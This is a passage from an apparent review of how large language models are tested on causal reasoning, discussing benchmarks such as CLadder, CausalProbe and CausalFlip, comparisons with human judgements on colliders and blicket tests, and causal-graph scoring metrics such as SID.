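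Kıcıman and colleagues treat recalled knowledge as legitimate. Analysts usually draw a causal graph from what they know about the subject before they examine the data, and a language model could replace the expert at that stage while established methods handle the rest of the analysis. That is a good reason to use them, and the 97% result supports it for familiar subjects. The result provides little evidence about how the models would perform when the relationship between variables is unknown, which is when causal discovery is needed.

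### Invented names

CLadder is a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions that some of the Corr2Cause researchers published in 2023. A typical question gives some probabilities in words and asks whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery, so the answer requires a calculation. Some questions are about familiar things such as smoking and cancer, while others use made-up words.

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced the names in the familiar questions with X1, X2 and so on. On questions about interventions, average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.2% for five small models and from 64.2% to 57.5% for nine larger ones. Guessing would score about 50%. Among the small models, accuracy fell by 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on questions about smoking, but rose by 9 on questions about water. Accuracy did not fall on questions that asked only about observed probabilities. This is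 roughly what one would expect if the models had been answering from what they knew about vaccines and smoking.

However, the substitution damaged some questions. In one of the three examples Yu and Zhou print, freckles are X3 where the text gives their probability but X2 where it asks about them, so the new question is about a different variable. In another, "drinking coffee" becomes "X2 coffee" while "drink coffee" is unchanged, and the reader has to guess that the two refer to the same variable. Such damage may be rare, because Yu and Zhou picked examples in which the model's confidence fell furthest. They mention only occasional, mildly ungrammatical phrases and don't count the damaged questions, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from them.

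As a check, they made the same substitution in questions that already used made-up words, and the drop disappeared. But the models were already close to chance on those questions, so their scores had little room to fall. One model answered "no" to every question about interventions.

Yu and Zhou report larger drops on CRASS and e-CARE, two multiple-choice tests of everyday causal reasoning. When they replaced every noun with a placeholder, the larger models' scores fell by about 30 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE. Unlike CLadder's questions, these contain no probabilities to calculate from, so replacing the nouns removes the information needed to answer. For example, nobody can work out what would have happened if "the X1" had landed on "the X2". The drops confirm that these tests depend on knowledge, but don't show that the models can't reason.

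#### Room to calculate

Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, found much smaller effects on CLadder. They made two new versions of each of 1,000 familiar questions. One version replaced the effect with something unrelated, such as ice cream sales in a question about smoking, and the other replaced both cause and effect with random four-letter words. The researchers checked every new question by hand.

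| Model | Familiar | Unrelated effect | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 82.4 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini | 86.3 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| Average of 13 models | 77.3 | 75.9 | 74.2 |

The results probably differ mainly because Yu and Zhou asked for a one-word answer, while Shrestha and colleagues let the models work through the problem first. Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3 on questions about interventions. With the substitutions, its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 54.8% when it had to answer at once, but only from 87.3% to 86.3% when it could calculate first. The comparison is rough because the samples and substitutions also differed, but it suggests that a capable model relies on familiar names mostly when it can't do the calculation before answering.

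Smaller models rely more on intuitive answers, even when they have room to calculate. Shrestha and colleagues read 100 wrong answers from each of two models and found that GPT-4o mini had answered intuitively instead of calculating in 40, compared with 23 for GPT-4o.

*CausalLink* (2025) avoids everyday subjects. Models intervene on moving geometric shapes that affect one another according to a graph the builders chose. Reliable reasoning about two or three shapes began to appear in models with 14 billion parameters, but GPT-4o fell below chance as the number of shapes grew. Even meaningless names can carry clues, as the alphabetical order of the names in Corr2Cause probably did.

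### News from after the training data

A model that can't have read about an event may have to reason about it. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built the benchmark CausalProbe 2024 on this idea. They collected BBC and Guardian articles published from January to April 2024, after the training cutoffs of all four models they tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the articles into questions about causes and effects, each with a short background passage. In the easy version, it imitated an existing set of causal questions. In the hard version, it also invented false cause-effect pairs as wrong answers.

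| Benchmark | Source of the text | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Before 2011 | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | Before 2020 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalNet | Written by ChatGPT | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe, easy | News from 2024 | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | News from 2024 | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

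Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge and cannot derive new knowledge. They say that scores fall steadily as the text gets newer, but in their own table three of the four models scored higher on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE.

Scores on CausalProbe depend on how the questions are written. Its two versions come from the same articles, so they are equally recent, but every model scored five to seven points lower on the hard version. The way the questions were written could therefore also explain part of the gap between CausalProbe and the older tests.

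Chi and colleagues tested whether CausalProbe's text was new to the models by examining the least predictable words in each passage. The method assumes that unseen text contains more words to which the model gives a very low probability. They report average negative log-likelihoods, which are larger for less predictable words, and the values are larger for COPA than for CausalProbe. Under the method's assumption, COPA would be the unfamiliar text, but Chi and colleagues concluded the opposite. The publication dates are better evidence that CausalProbe was new, and its values may be lower simply because its longer news passages are easier to predict.

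A more basic problem is that new events mostly follow old patterns. A flood in February 2024 closes roads for the same reason earlier floods did. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have read about a similar event. The passage supplied with each question may also state the cause outright, so the model only has to read it. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) casts further doubt on the whole approach because it found that models did no better on causal questions about texts in a large public training collection than on questions about texts outside it. However, that study examined single exposure, and models may need to see a text a hundred times or more to memorise it reliably.

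CausalProbe also no longer tests current models on unseen news, because their training data extends well past April 2024. Benchmark builders would have to write new questions for each generation of models, and a fall in scores could then mean that the new questions were harder.

### Stories that contradict common sense

A story can contradict common knowledge, so that a model answering from memory gets the question wrong. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write stories based on causal graphs. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, which improves her thinking. The question is whether the stressful job leads to happiness in this story. The answer is "yes", although general knowledge suggests "no".

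For a more realistic version, the researchers took chains of three to nine events from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims extracted from web pages. They prompted the model to identify atypical effects, and about 5% of the relations conflicted with its prior knowledge. They compared 100 stories containing such conflicts with 100 without them. The stories used either sentences written by a model or the original sentences from the web.

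| Sentences | Conflict with prior knowledge | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer read off the model's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | No | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Written by a model | Yes | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| From the web | No | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| From the web | Yes | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

For the last column, the model drew a causal graph of the whole story, and a program followed the arrows to get the answer. The model could evidently identify most of the links, but it often didn't use them when asked directly about a pair of events.

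However, the answer key favours the graph method, because the key and the program both treat every event in a chain as a cause of all the later ones. In one CauseNet chain, streambank erosion leads through several steps to higher prices. A model could reasonably doubt that conclusion if the sentences come from different web pages about different places, but it would lose a mark that the program gets by following the arrows. This weakens the result for web sentences in particular.

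#### The order of telling

Yamin and colleagues also varied the order in which a story mentions its events. One story begins with a charity fundraiser, followed by the successful wine tasting that made it possible, and then the art exhibition that led to the tasting. The causal language is explicit, and three graduate students who had not seen the graphs recovered the correct order in over 98% of a random sample of 150 stories.

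GPT-4o did very well when stories mentioned causes before effects, but much worse when the order was reversed. It tended to treat whatever was mentioned first as the cause. Asking it to reason step by step or giving it worked examples made little difference. Drawing a graph solved the problem, and answers read off the graph were as good for reversed stories as for the others. The unclear meaning of long chains can't explain the gap between the two orders, because the answer key treats the chains the same way in both.

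The benefit disappeared when the researchers gave the model both the graph and the story. The altered graphs that Sun and colleagues used on Corr2Cause also lost most of their influence when the model had the original description. A written graph seems to help most when the model doesn't have the text.

The synthetic chains had 4 to 20 events. Accuracy fell as the chains got longer, mainly in stories that reversed the order of events or contradicted common sense, where the models were already weaker. The graphs stayed accurate in most of these cases.

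GPT-4o did slightly worse on stories with forks or colliders than on simple chains, but the difference was far smaller than the effect of order or prior knowledge. On the CauseNet stories, drawing a graph did little to reduce this difference. The stories state causes outright, such as a power cut and flooded streets causing a traffic jam, so these results don't show whether the model can infer a collider from which variables are independent. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may handle reversed stories better.

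### CausalFlip

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) is a benchmark designed to mislead models that rely on similarity between questions. It consists of pairs of questions about the same three events, with nearly the same wording but opposite answers. One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that gives a test question the same answer as the most similar training question will always be wrong.

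The benchmark has three sets, one each for forks (labeled "confounders"), chains and colliders. Each set has equal numbers of pairs with the "base" structure it is named after and pairs with an "opposite" structure, which reverses both answers.

| Set | Base structure | Opposite structure | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | X←Z→Y | X→Y, Z affects neither | Does X cause Y during Z? | Does Z cause both X and Y? |
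| Chain | X→Y→Z | X→Z, Y plays no part | Does X directly cause Z, given Y? | Does X raise Y, which raises Z? |
| Collider | X→Z←Y | X→Y, Z plays no part | Does X cause Y, given Z? | Do X and Y each cause Z? |

In the base structure, a fork, the answer to question 1 is "no" and the answer to question 2 is "yes". For example, X is umbrella sales, Y is traffic jams and Z is the monsoon season. Umbrella sales don't cause traffic jams, but the monsoon causes both. In the opposite structure, the answers are "yes" and "no", as when X is typing practice, Y is typing speed and Z is city budget week. Practice improves speed, and the city's budget affects neither.

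Without the opposite structures, a model could learn that question 1 always gets a "no". The builders also wrote half of the pairs as questions and half as statements to judge, so that the phrasing would not predict the answer. They replaced events that appeared too often in one category and questions that closely resembled many others.

#### Training with and without reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 1,000 questions from each set. They trained one version only on questions and answers, and another to write a short causal explanation before answering. For a third, which they call implicit causal reasoning, they gradually stopped training on the explanation, starting with its first words, while continuing to train on the answer.

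| Set | Before training | Answers only | Written reasoning | Implicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 52.9 | 52.4 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Chain | 61.2 | 63.9 | 69.0 | 75.7 |
| Collider | 62.9 | 65.5 | 85.6 | 84.9 |

A second 3-billion-parameter model, IBM's PowerMoE-3B, scored between 50.0% and 52.8% after training on answers only, slightly lower than before. The researchers did not train it with reasoning.

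They conclude that answer-only training fails because the model relies on similar wording. The scores don't fit that explanation well. A model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would score 0%, not 52% or 65%. Answer-only training changed each of Llama's scores by at most three points, so the model probably learned very little. That would not be surprising, since the training lasted only three passes through the data and adjusted a small set of added weights.

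#### Ways to score well without inferring causes

The paired split also has a loophole. A program could score 100% without any causal information by finding the training question with the same three events and giving the opposite answer. An ordinary model is unlikely to learn this rule during training, because the training set never contains both questions of a pair. But a developer who had read the paper could easily write such a program.

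The written reasoning may also reveal test answers. For question 1 about a fork, the training text explains that no causal path leads from X to Y and that adjusting for Z closes the "backdoor" path through their common cause. This identifies Z as the cause of both, which is the answer to question 2 in the test set. A model that remembers the explanation for umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon only has to recall it to answer question 2. This could account for much of the jump from 52% to about 90% on forks.

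Even without the training set, a model can use the events in a question as a clue. All three events are causally connected in every base structure, but in every opposite structure one of them, like the city budget week, has no causal connection to the others. A model that can tell whether one event is unconnected can therefore identify the structure and use the type of question to work out the answer, without knowing the direction of any arrow. The builders checked how often events appear and how similar the questions are, but not how closely the events within a question are related.

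A model also can't derive the answers from the questions, because they contain no data or causal graph. It must already know that umbrella sales don't cause traffic jams. CausalFlip changes how a model can use its knowledge, but the model still needs that knowledge to answer.

#### The irrelevant prefix

To see whether a model depends on wording, the researchers also placed the same irrelevant sentences before every explanation in the training data. With written reasoning, accuracy fell by 16 points on average, to between 54.7% and 71.0%. With implicit reasoning, it fell by 9 points, to between 69.2% and 76.9%.

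The researchers take this as evidence that implicit reasoning depends less on wording. But their method removes the explanation from training starting with its first words, which is where they put the irrelevant sentences. The model trained on written reasoning had to learn to produce those sentences before every answer, while the implicit reasoning model gradually stopped learning them. The result may reflect where the researchers put the sentences more than it reflects causal reasoning.

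Testing models on entirely new sets of events would close two of these loopholes, the reversal rule and the explanations that give away the partner's answer. Giving a model credit only when it gets both questions in a pair right would stop it from gaining by always answering "yes". The odd event out would still be a problem, but choosing three events that all seem related, even when one has no effect, could fix it.

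### The effect of the prompt

A benchmark score also depends on the prompt. CausalCoT, a prompt published with CLadder, has a model identify the graph, choose a formula and calculate the answer. In 2023, it raised GPT-4's accuracy on CLadder from 62.0% to 70.4%. When Shrestha and colleagues tried it on the newer GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 79.6%, averaged over familiar and altered questions. With a simple request to think step by step, accuracy was 83.2%. The five small models in Yu and Zhou's study failed to give a usable answer 15% to 70% of the time when prompted with CausalCoT.

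Shrestha and colleagues got the best result, 90.8%, by having GPT-4o write a program that used a causal inference library. The gain was largest for counterfactual questions, where accuracy on familiar subjects rose from 70.1% to 92.5%. As with code on Corr2Cause, the software can then do the calculation instead of the model.

A prompt can reduce the effect of familiar names and still make models less accurate. Yu and Zhou tested one that asked models to list the arrows and write down the intervention before answering. Accuracy fell from 62.6% to 57.2% on questions with familiar names and from 55.6% to 53.4% on questions with placeholders, which narrowed the gap from 7.0 to 3.8 points.

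The description of the variables can matter as much as the instructions. In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026) used the Asia network, a standard example with eight variables about travel, smoking, lung disease and symptoms. They gave models the variable names alone, the names with short descriptions, or the names with descriptions that also contained causal hints. For each pair of variables, they asked separately how likely it was that there was a direct causal link and how likely it was that there was none.

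Given only names, GPT-4.1-mini scored 29 and GPT-4.1 scored 71 on a version of F1 that also penalises uncertain answers. Given the most detailed descriptions, they scored 84 and 82. Those descriptions revealed parts of the graph, so they tested the models' reading more than their causal knowledge.

Patel and colleagues also report a nearly perfect score for GPT-5.2. None of the models received any patient data, and the Asia network appears throughout the literature on causal graphs. GPT-5.2 may have inferred the links from medical knowledge or recalled the graph. The study included no memorisation test that could distinguish the two.

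## Graded judgements on chains, forks and colliders, compared with people's

Psychologists have long used a different test of causal reasoning, in which they tell people the causal graph, or let them work it out in a few trials, and then ask for a number, such as how likely an event is or how strongly one thing causes another. A wrong number has a size and a direction, so researchers can check whether a language model errs in the same way as people. A model also gains less from recalling facts about the subject, because the question supplies the graph.

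### Explaining away

*Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning* uses the example of lights that can go out because of a blown fuse or a power cut. The two causes share an effect, so the graph is a collider. Suppose the causes are independent, each has a probability of 0.5, and either one always puts the lights out. There are then four equally likely cases: both causes, only the blown fuse, only the power cut, or neither.

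If the lights go out, three equally likely cases remain: only the fuse has blown, only the power has been cut, or both. The fuse has blown in two of the three, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 2/3. If we then hear of a power cut, the fuse has blown in one of the two remaining cases, so its probability returns to 0.5. The power cut fully accounts for the darkness, so the darkness is no longer evidence about the fuse. Psychologists call this explaining away. If we hear instead that there was no power cut, the fuse must have blown, and its probability rises to 1. The difference between 1 and 0.5 measures the strength of the effect.

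Someone who merely associated fuses, power cuts and darkness with one another would wrongly think a blown fuse more likely after hearing of a power cut. When the lights are out, a power cut makes a blown fuse less likely because it already explains the darkness. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) reports that people do tend to explain away in this manner, but less than the causal structure predicts.

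### The test for forks and chains

In a fork or a chain, once the middle variable is known, learning one outer variable should not change the probability of the other. Chicken pox, for example, forms a fork because it causes both fever and spots. Suppose half the patients have it, and each symptom has a probability of 0.8 with the disease and 0.2 without it. Before a diagnosis, seeing spots raises the probability of fever from 0.5 to 0.68. After a diagnosis of chicken pox, the probability of fever is 0.8 with or without spots.

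People often fail this test. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* reports that people rate one effect as more likely when the other is present and less likely when it is absent, even though they know whether the cause is present. One proposed explanation, the mutation sampler, is that people imagine a few concrete cases, starting from one in which everything is present or everything is absent. If they stop early, the variables agree too often in their sample, so everything seems positively related. This bias would also weaken explaining away. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists overly cautious answers as a third common error.

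### Language models on the collider

In 2025, Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave four language models collider problems that 48 undergraduates had answered for an earlier study. Their paper, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, uses stories about weather, economics and sociology. In one, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Each story has 11 questions, such as how likely, from 0 to 100, a society with normal mobility is to have high urbanisation.

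| | Correlation with people's answers | Fit to a causal model | Effect present, other cause present | Effect present, other cause absent | Treats causes as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.77 | Small fall | Small rise | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | Rise (wrong) | Rise under 2 points | No |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.88 | Small fall | Large rise | Yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 0.83 | Rise (wrong) | Large rise | Yes |
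| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.88 | Largest fall | Rise under 2 points | Yes |

The fourth and fifth columns show how the judged probability of one cause changes with information about the other. No model got both parts of explaining away clearly right. Gemini's answers correlated best with people's, but it lacked their tendency to treat independent causes as related. A high correlation across all 11 questions may therefore mostly reflect agreement on easy points, such as the fact that causes make their effects more likely.

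A good fit in the third column means only that the answers are consistent with *some* collider, not that they are correct, because the researchers chose the strengths of the causes separately for each person or model to match the answers. Three models beat people on this measure, which Dettki and colleagues attribute partly to people's associative bias. Imprecision in people's answers may also contribute, since people moved a slider that started at 50, while the models gave a number at the setting that makes their output least random.

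These results also depend on the details of the test. A February 2025 preprint by Dettki and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.37 between Gemini's judgements and people's, and Gemini failed to explain away. The final paper used a reworded prompt and specified Gemini 1.5 Pro, so either the wording or the model could explain the difference.

In a follow-up, *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 models, including newer ones. Most explained away more strongly than people did and treated the causes as independent. The researchers also replaced the variables' names with random strings and added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers throughout. Smaller and older models were less stable, though step-by-step reasoning helped many of them.

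### Causes that nobody mentions

The stories do not say how common each cause is or how reliably it works, so no single number is correct. They also leave open whether anything else can produce the effect. The follow-up describes such possibilities with a standard formula, the leaky noisy-OR:

P(E=1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the causes' strengths, and b is the probability that unmentioned causes produce the effect. The fuse example has m₁ = m₂ = 1 and b = 0. The table compares this example with a case in which unmentioned causes produce the effect two-thirds of the time.

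| What we know | Probability of the first cause, b = 0 | Probability of the first cause, b = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The effect occurred | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| The effect occurred, second cause present | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The effect occurred, second cause absent | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The strength of explaining away falls from 0.5 to 0.1, about what people showed in these experiments. A value of 2/3 would be absurd for household lights, but not for social mobility, which depends on schools, taxes and much else. So a person whose explaining away looks too weak may be reasoning correctly but assuming more causes.

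This defence of people has limits, because the model fitted to their answers already allows for unmentioned causes. With the model's average settings, the effect would occur about 23% of the time without either stated cause, and explaining away should be about 0.18, which is still more than people showed. This comparison is rough, because average settings don't reflect differences between people. Unmentioned causes of the effect also can't explain why people treat the two stated causes as related. A hidden common cause of the two could explain it, and urbanisation and religion may well be connected in real societies. But the experimenters varied whether high or low values had the causal role, and found no significant effect on people's answers.

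Most models in the follow-up relied more heavily on the stated causes than people did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated them as almost the only causes. That is a sensible way to read a puzzle, but it would be a poor way to read a patient's notes, which may not mention the illness. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't specify which approach to take. A benchmark builder can remove the ambiguity by stating the probabilities, including b, as CLadder does in its numerical questions, but the test then measures calculation and no longer shows what a model assumes when the information is incomplete.

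### Judged strength in chains and forks

In *Chain Versus Common Cause*, Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues asked about 300 people how likely one event is to lead to another. Some read a chain, such as high interest rates causing loan defaults, which then push up inflation. Others read a fork, in which the defaults caused both inflation and a second effect, or a control text that mentioned only the defaults and inflation. All rated the same link, here from defaults to inflation, and its strength should not depend on what causes the defaults or what else they cause.

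People rated the link 8.7 points higher in a chain than in a fork, and 7.5 points higher than in the control. Ratings for the fork and the control did not differ significantly. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that people see the middle of a chain as a mechanism and therefore trust it more. The evidence that people rate chains higher is weaker than the p-values of 0.010 and 0.014 suggest, because the Bayes factors for the same comparisons are 0.71 and 0.86. Values just below 1 mean that the data fit "no difference" at least as well.

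Keshmirian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Luminous Supreme Control the same questions, 100 times at each of 21 levels of randomness. The average ratings were 67.6 for chains, 64.9 for forks and 55.1 for the control. Like people, the models rated chains above forks, which the researchers call a similar bias. But the models' gap was about 3 points, a third of people's, and they rated forks almost 10 points above the control, which people did not. At the lowest level of randomness, GPT-4 showed no difference between chains and forks.

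### Finding the blickets

In the blicket test, which psychologists devised for young children, participants have to find the causal structure themselves, whereas the experimenter supplies it in the tests described so far. Some objects, called blickets, switch on a machine. One blicket is enough under the "any" rule, while the "all" rule requires every blicket to be on the machine. Both rules have the same causal graph, a collider with the blickets as causes, and differ only in the equation for the machine.

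GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the test into a text game. A model moved one object at a time on or off the machine, for up to 32 steps, and then had to identify which objects were blickets. Two of the four or eight objects were blickets. There are 32 possible combinations of blickets and rule with four objects, and 512 with eight.

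Models did worse with more objects and under the "all" rule. The "all" rule is not inherently harder, since a program that always chose the most informative move solved both versions every time, in a similar number of moves. Under the "any" rule, one can add objects to an empty machine one by one and see which switch it on. The reverse works under the "all" rule, where one can fill the machine and remove objects one by one to see which removals switch it off. But an agent that only tries single objects never switches the machine on under the "all" rule.

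Poor exploration caused only some of the errors. GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the program's complete observations, which left only one possible answer. All the models improved under the "all" rule, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse than under the "any" rule. Unlike errors in the collider stories, these can't be justified by assumptions about unmentioned causes.

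The researchers also had the model list many different hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose moves that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, the gap between the two rules disappeared. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures a related fault by having the model state its guess as it goes along and comparing the number of its tests that fit that guess with the number that don't.

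#### Newer models and adults who can experiment

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 306 adults a version with four objects. A third of the adults chose their own tests, as the models did. The table shows how often each got both the rule and the objects right.

| | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 67% | 94% |
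| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules, although its 24 trials per rule were only six set-ups repeated four times. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models remained below the top human performers under the "all" rule, but no model could have beaten those people on accuracy, because they had to get everything right to count as top performers. The six top performers did need fewer tests, averaging 8.5 compared with 10.4 in GPT-5's successful trials.

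The "any" rule may now be too easy to be a useful test. Every agent in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) solved it in every run, so that benchmark's difficulty lies in the "all" rule.

Another third of the adults watched someone else's tests. Under the "all" rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests, although both groups saw the same evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues compared language models with adults who had only watched in an earlier study. Like those adults, and unlike four-year-olds, most models favoured the "any" rule even when the evidence pointed to the "all" rule. Adults who can experiment show much less of that bias, so how closely a model resembles people depends partly on whether those people could experiment.

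### Similar errors, different origins

GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that models picked up the bias from text written by adults, but they did not test this, and they warn that similar behaviour does not imply the same mechanism. For example, GPT-3.5 treated independent causes in the collider stories as related, as people do, but its error probably had a different origin. When Dettki and colleagues fitted the mutation sampler to the answers, people's answers matched a process that stops after about four samples, while GPT-3.5's matched one that runs for about 38, long enough for the starting point to have little influence.

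Keshmirian and colleagues argue that experience of intervening in the world can't be the only source of people's mistaken preference for chains, since models trained on text show it too. That inference is fair if the models' preference is the same as people's, but the ratings for forks make this doubtful.

Errors are also weak evidence that a model lacks understanding. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) describes 1,000 medical scenarios in which the information did not establish that a treatment worked. In a typical case of this kind, 75% of patients recover with the treatment and 75% recover without it. Every model tested still inferred an effect, which the researchers took as support for the view that models reproduce causal language without understanding it. But psychologists use this task because people make the same mistake, so the same argument would suggest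 that people lack understanding too.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asks whether people, too, rely on familiar patterns in everyday reasoning. People are better, for instance, at working out directions for someone north of Chicago than for someone north of a painting. The paper acknowledges that people and models may instead both have an abstract reasoning ability that shows only in some situations. Changing the wording while keeping the causal structure fixed would help separate these explanations. The 2026 collider study did this for models but has no human answers to the reworded questions.

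## Scoring: graph distances, chance levels and abstention

A predicted causal graph can be wrong in several ways, and the common scores weight those mistakes differently. Two researchers who run the same algorithms on the same data can therefore pick different algorithms as the best if they use different scores.

Precision is the share of reported arrows that are right, and recall is the share of true arrows found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Some papers compute all three scores on the links between variables, ignoring their direction. The structural Hamming distance counts the arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the predicted graph into the true graph.

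*Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) proposed counting wrong predictions instead of wrong arrows. The distance covers every ordered pair of variables, or p(p − 1) pairs for p variables. For each pair, one uses the guessed graph to predict how setting the first variable affects the second. If the guess has an arrow from the second to the first, the prediction is "no effect". Otherwise, one estimates the effect from the data, holding fixed the first variable's direct causes in the guessed graph. The pair counts as an error if the prediction is wrong for at least one distribution that fits the true graph.

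### Two wrong guesses about a chain

Suppose the true graph is A→B→C, with both standardised coefficients equal to 0.8. One guess is the fork A←B→C, which reverses the first arrow, and another keeps A→B but omits B→C. Each is one change from the true graph, so both have a Hamming distance of 1. The table shows the effect an analyst would predict from each graph.

| Set | Watch | True effect | Fork A←B→C | A→B only |
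|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.8 | 0 (wrong) | 0.8 |
| A | C | 0.64 | 0 (wrong) | 0.64 |
| B | A | 0 | 0.8 (wrong) | 0 |
| B | C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | A | 0 | 0 | 0.64 (wrong) |
| C | B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 (wrong) |
| Wrong pairs | | | 3 | 2 |

In the fork, B causes A, so the analyst predicts that setting A will not change B. To estimate A's effect on C, the analyst holds B fixed, which removes the effect.

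In the second guess, A has no causes to hold fixed, so the analyst takes the plain correlation of 0.64 as A's effect on C. This value happens to be correct, even though the guess has no path from A to C. The same procedure wrongly makes C appear to affect A and B. Someone who followed the arrows instead would make two different mistakes, concluding that neither A nor B affects C.

The next table adds three more guesses. Its last column gives the Hamming distance between equivalence classes.

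| Guess | F1 | F1, ignoring direction | Hamming distance | Intervention distance | Hamming distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork A←B→C | 50 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A→B only | 67 | 67 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| True chain plus A→C | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed chain A←B←C | 0 | 100 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| No arrows | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The fork scores lower than the incomplete graph on F1, higher when arrow direction is ignored, and the same on Hamming distance. Its intervention distance is no better than that of a graph with no arrows.

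The third guess scores a perfect 0 on intervention distance despite its extra arrow. Peters and Bühlmann proved that the distance is 0 exactly when the guess contains every true arrow, however many others it adds. An extra arrow only makes the analyst hold one more variable fixed, which does no harm with unlimited data but makes estimates from a small sample less precise. They suggest also reporting the difference between the number of arrows in the guess and in the true graph. A reversed arrow can do much more harm. In their five-variable example, one reversal makes 8 of the 20 predictions wrong, the most that a single change can in a graph of that size.

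### Scoring against the equivalence class

With linear equations and Gaussian noise, observations alone could not have ruled out the fork, so marking it wrong penalises bad luck. A scorer can instead compare equivalence classes, drawing each class as a single graph with an arrow where the link points the same way in every member and a plain link where it doesn't. The chain and the fork both become A–B–C, so the distance between them is 0. The incomplete graph still lacks a link, so it now scores worse than the fork.

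Intervention distance also has a version for classes, which counts only the pairs whose effect is the same in every member of the true class. The chain has no such pairs, so every guess scores 0, including the graph with no arrows. The result is meaningless unless the researcher also reports how many pairs the score covered.

If the answer key is a single graph but the algorithm returns a class, Peters and Bühlmann report the best and worst scores among its members. With perfect data, the PC algorithm returns A–B–C for the chain. The intervention distance of that class ranges from 0 for the true chain to 6 for the reversed one. If a benchmark scored only one member, the result would depend on which one it happened to pick.

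Scoring against the Markov equivalence class would be too lenient if the method also had data from interventions, or if non-Gaussian noise made the full graph identifiable. The answer key should orient every edge whose direction can be determined from the data and the stated assumptions.

### The same methods in a different order

Peters and Bühlmann compared four algorithms on 100 simulated systems, each with 40 variables and 100 observations. The table shows average distances from the true graph, with a range where the algorithm returns a class of graphs.

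| Method | Hamming distance | Intervention distance |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 22.6 | 91–124 |
| Conservative PC | 27.2 | 57–148 |
| Greedy search assuming equal noise variances | 43.7 | 37 |
| Greedy equivalence search (GES) | 45.4 | 59–66 |
| Random graph | 377.9 | 119 |

PC has the best Hamming distance, but its best-case intervention distance is the worst of the four algorithms, and its worst-case intervention distance is no better than a random graph's. In smaller systems of five variables, the random graph had a better intervention distance than PC's worst case in 77 of 100 runs, but a better Hamming distance in only 8. Peters and Bühlmann conclude that PC finds links more reliably than directions. The greedy search that ranked first on intervention distance had some advantage, because the simulated noise variances were equal, which makes the full graph identifiable.

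All four algorithms look good next to the random graph's Hamming distance of 378 because it is a very weak baseline. The true graphs had about 30 arrows on average, whereas the random ones had anywhere from none to all 780 possible links. A graph with no arrows would have had a distance of about 30, which is better than both greedy searches.

### What guessing scores

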